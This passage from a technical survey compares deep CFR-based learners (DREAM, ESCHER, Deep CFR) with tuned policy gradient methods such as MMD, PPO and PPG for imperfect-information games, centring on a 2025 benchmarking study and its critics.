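DREAM, ESCHER, hierarchical Deep CFR and Xu and colleagues' methods train a value network on full histories, so the learner needs every player's hidden information during training. That information is available when one program plays both sides, but not when a human opponent folds without showing any cards. NFSP and outcome-sampled Deep CFR do not need it, and neither does the value network in Neural ReCFR-B, which takes only the player's own infoset as input.

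Baselines can also require knowing the opponent's strategy. Plain outcome sampling avoids this because the opponent's action probabilities cancel. The methods of Xu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues average the estimated action values at the opponent's decisions as well as the player's own, so they need the opponent's strategy there.

The extra value network can take most of the training. Steinberger, Lerer and Brown found that it needed few steps, but Xu and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps per iteration and the advantage network for 750. Memory can also limit DREAM and ESCHER, which learn regrets from records of the whole run. McAleer and colleagues name this as a weakness when the data far exceed the memory. Xu and colleagues' bootstrapping learns regrets without these records, but the average strategy still uses a reservoir.

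### Policy gradients as a rival

All of these methods are complicated. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues tested whether the complexity improves results. NFSP usually did worse than policy gradient methods in their comparison, and they argued that policy gradient methods, properly tuned, do at least as well as learners based on CFR or fictitious play.

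Researchers had long assumed otherwise, because simple self-play can cycle. The argument starts from *magnetic mirror descent* (MMD), a policy gradient method from 2023 that rivalled CFR in small games. Its update is

$$\sigma_{t+1} = \arg\max_\sigma\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\sigma, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\sigma, \sigma_t),$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term favours good actions. The second pulls the strategy towards a fixed strategy $\rho$, such as uniform play, which damps the cycling. The last term keeps each step small. PPO and PPG, two general-purpose policy gradient methods, have similar parts, so Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had simply tuned them badly.

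The study compared seven methods in five games with 6 to 27 million infosets: a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of phantom tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 dark hex. It used fast programs, written for the study, to compute exact exploitability in these games. Each method was run three times with each of 50 settings per game, and its best five settings in each game were then run ten more times. The 7,000 runs, of 10 million steps each, took over 345,000 processor-hours.

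MMD, PPO and PPG performed about equally well and had the lowest exploitability overall. ESCHER, the only CFR-based method in the study, was not competitive in any game. Its starting settings came from its creators' experiments on phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, so unfamiliar games are unlikely to explain the result. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that ESCHER's uniform sampling makes it hard to cover the important situations.

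The study also gives a plausible reason why policy gradient methods did poorly in earlier papers. The weight on randomness that worked best was between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 for PPO. Xu and colleagues used fixed published settings for the two older policy gradient methods that did badly in their tests, and did not test PPO or MMD.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to this finding. Four of the five games are closely related. All the methods seemed to be still improving after 10 million steps, so a longer run might change the order. The study used ESCHER to represent all CFR-based methods and did not include DREAM or Deep CFR with external sampling. Xu and colleagues' methods came later, and neither group compared them with a well-tuned PPO, so these tests have not compared the strongest CFR-based learners with the strongest policy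 gradient methods.

Tabular CFR still does much better in games small enough for a table. In phantom tic-tac-toe, Discounted CFR had an exploitability of about 0.0004 after 512 complete iterations, while Rudolph and colleagues' MMD runs reached about 0.14, measured with a trained opponent. The study uses games of this size to compare methods intended for games too large for a table.

The simpler methods have some theoretical support. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that a policy gradient method can approach an equilibrium in self-play. "Best-iterate" means that the guarantee covers the best strategy found during the run, which may not be the last. The equilibrium is for a *regularised* game, whose payoffs include an extra term that stabilises learning, so it can differ somewhat from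 an equilibrium of the original game.

The closest thing to a rebuttal of the 2025 study is a criticism of its benchmarks. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that the study's games pose little difficulty for exploration, because a learner does not have to search long for a rare reward. The paper offers longer games in which exploration is harder, but it solves them with a regularised policy gradient method, so it doesn't defend the CFR-based learners.

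Other recent work compares policy gradient methods mainly with one another. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces VRPO, which reached at least 15% lower exploitability than MMD, PPG and two forms of PPO, with about 5% more computation. None of these baselines uses CFR. The test games are more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc.
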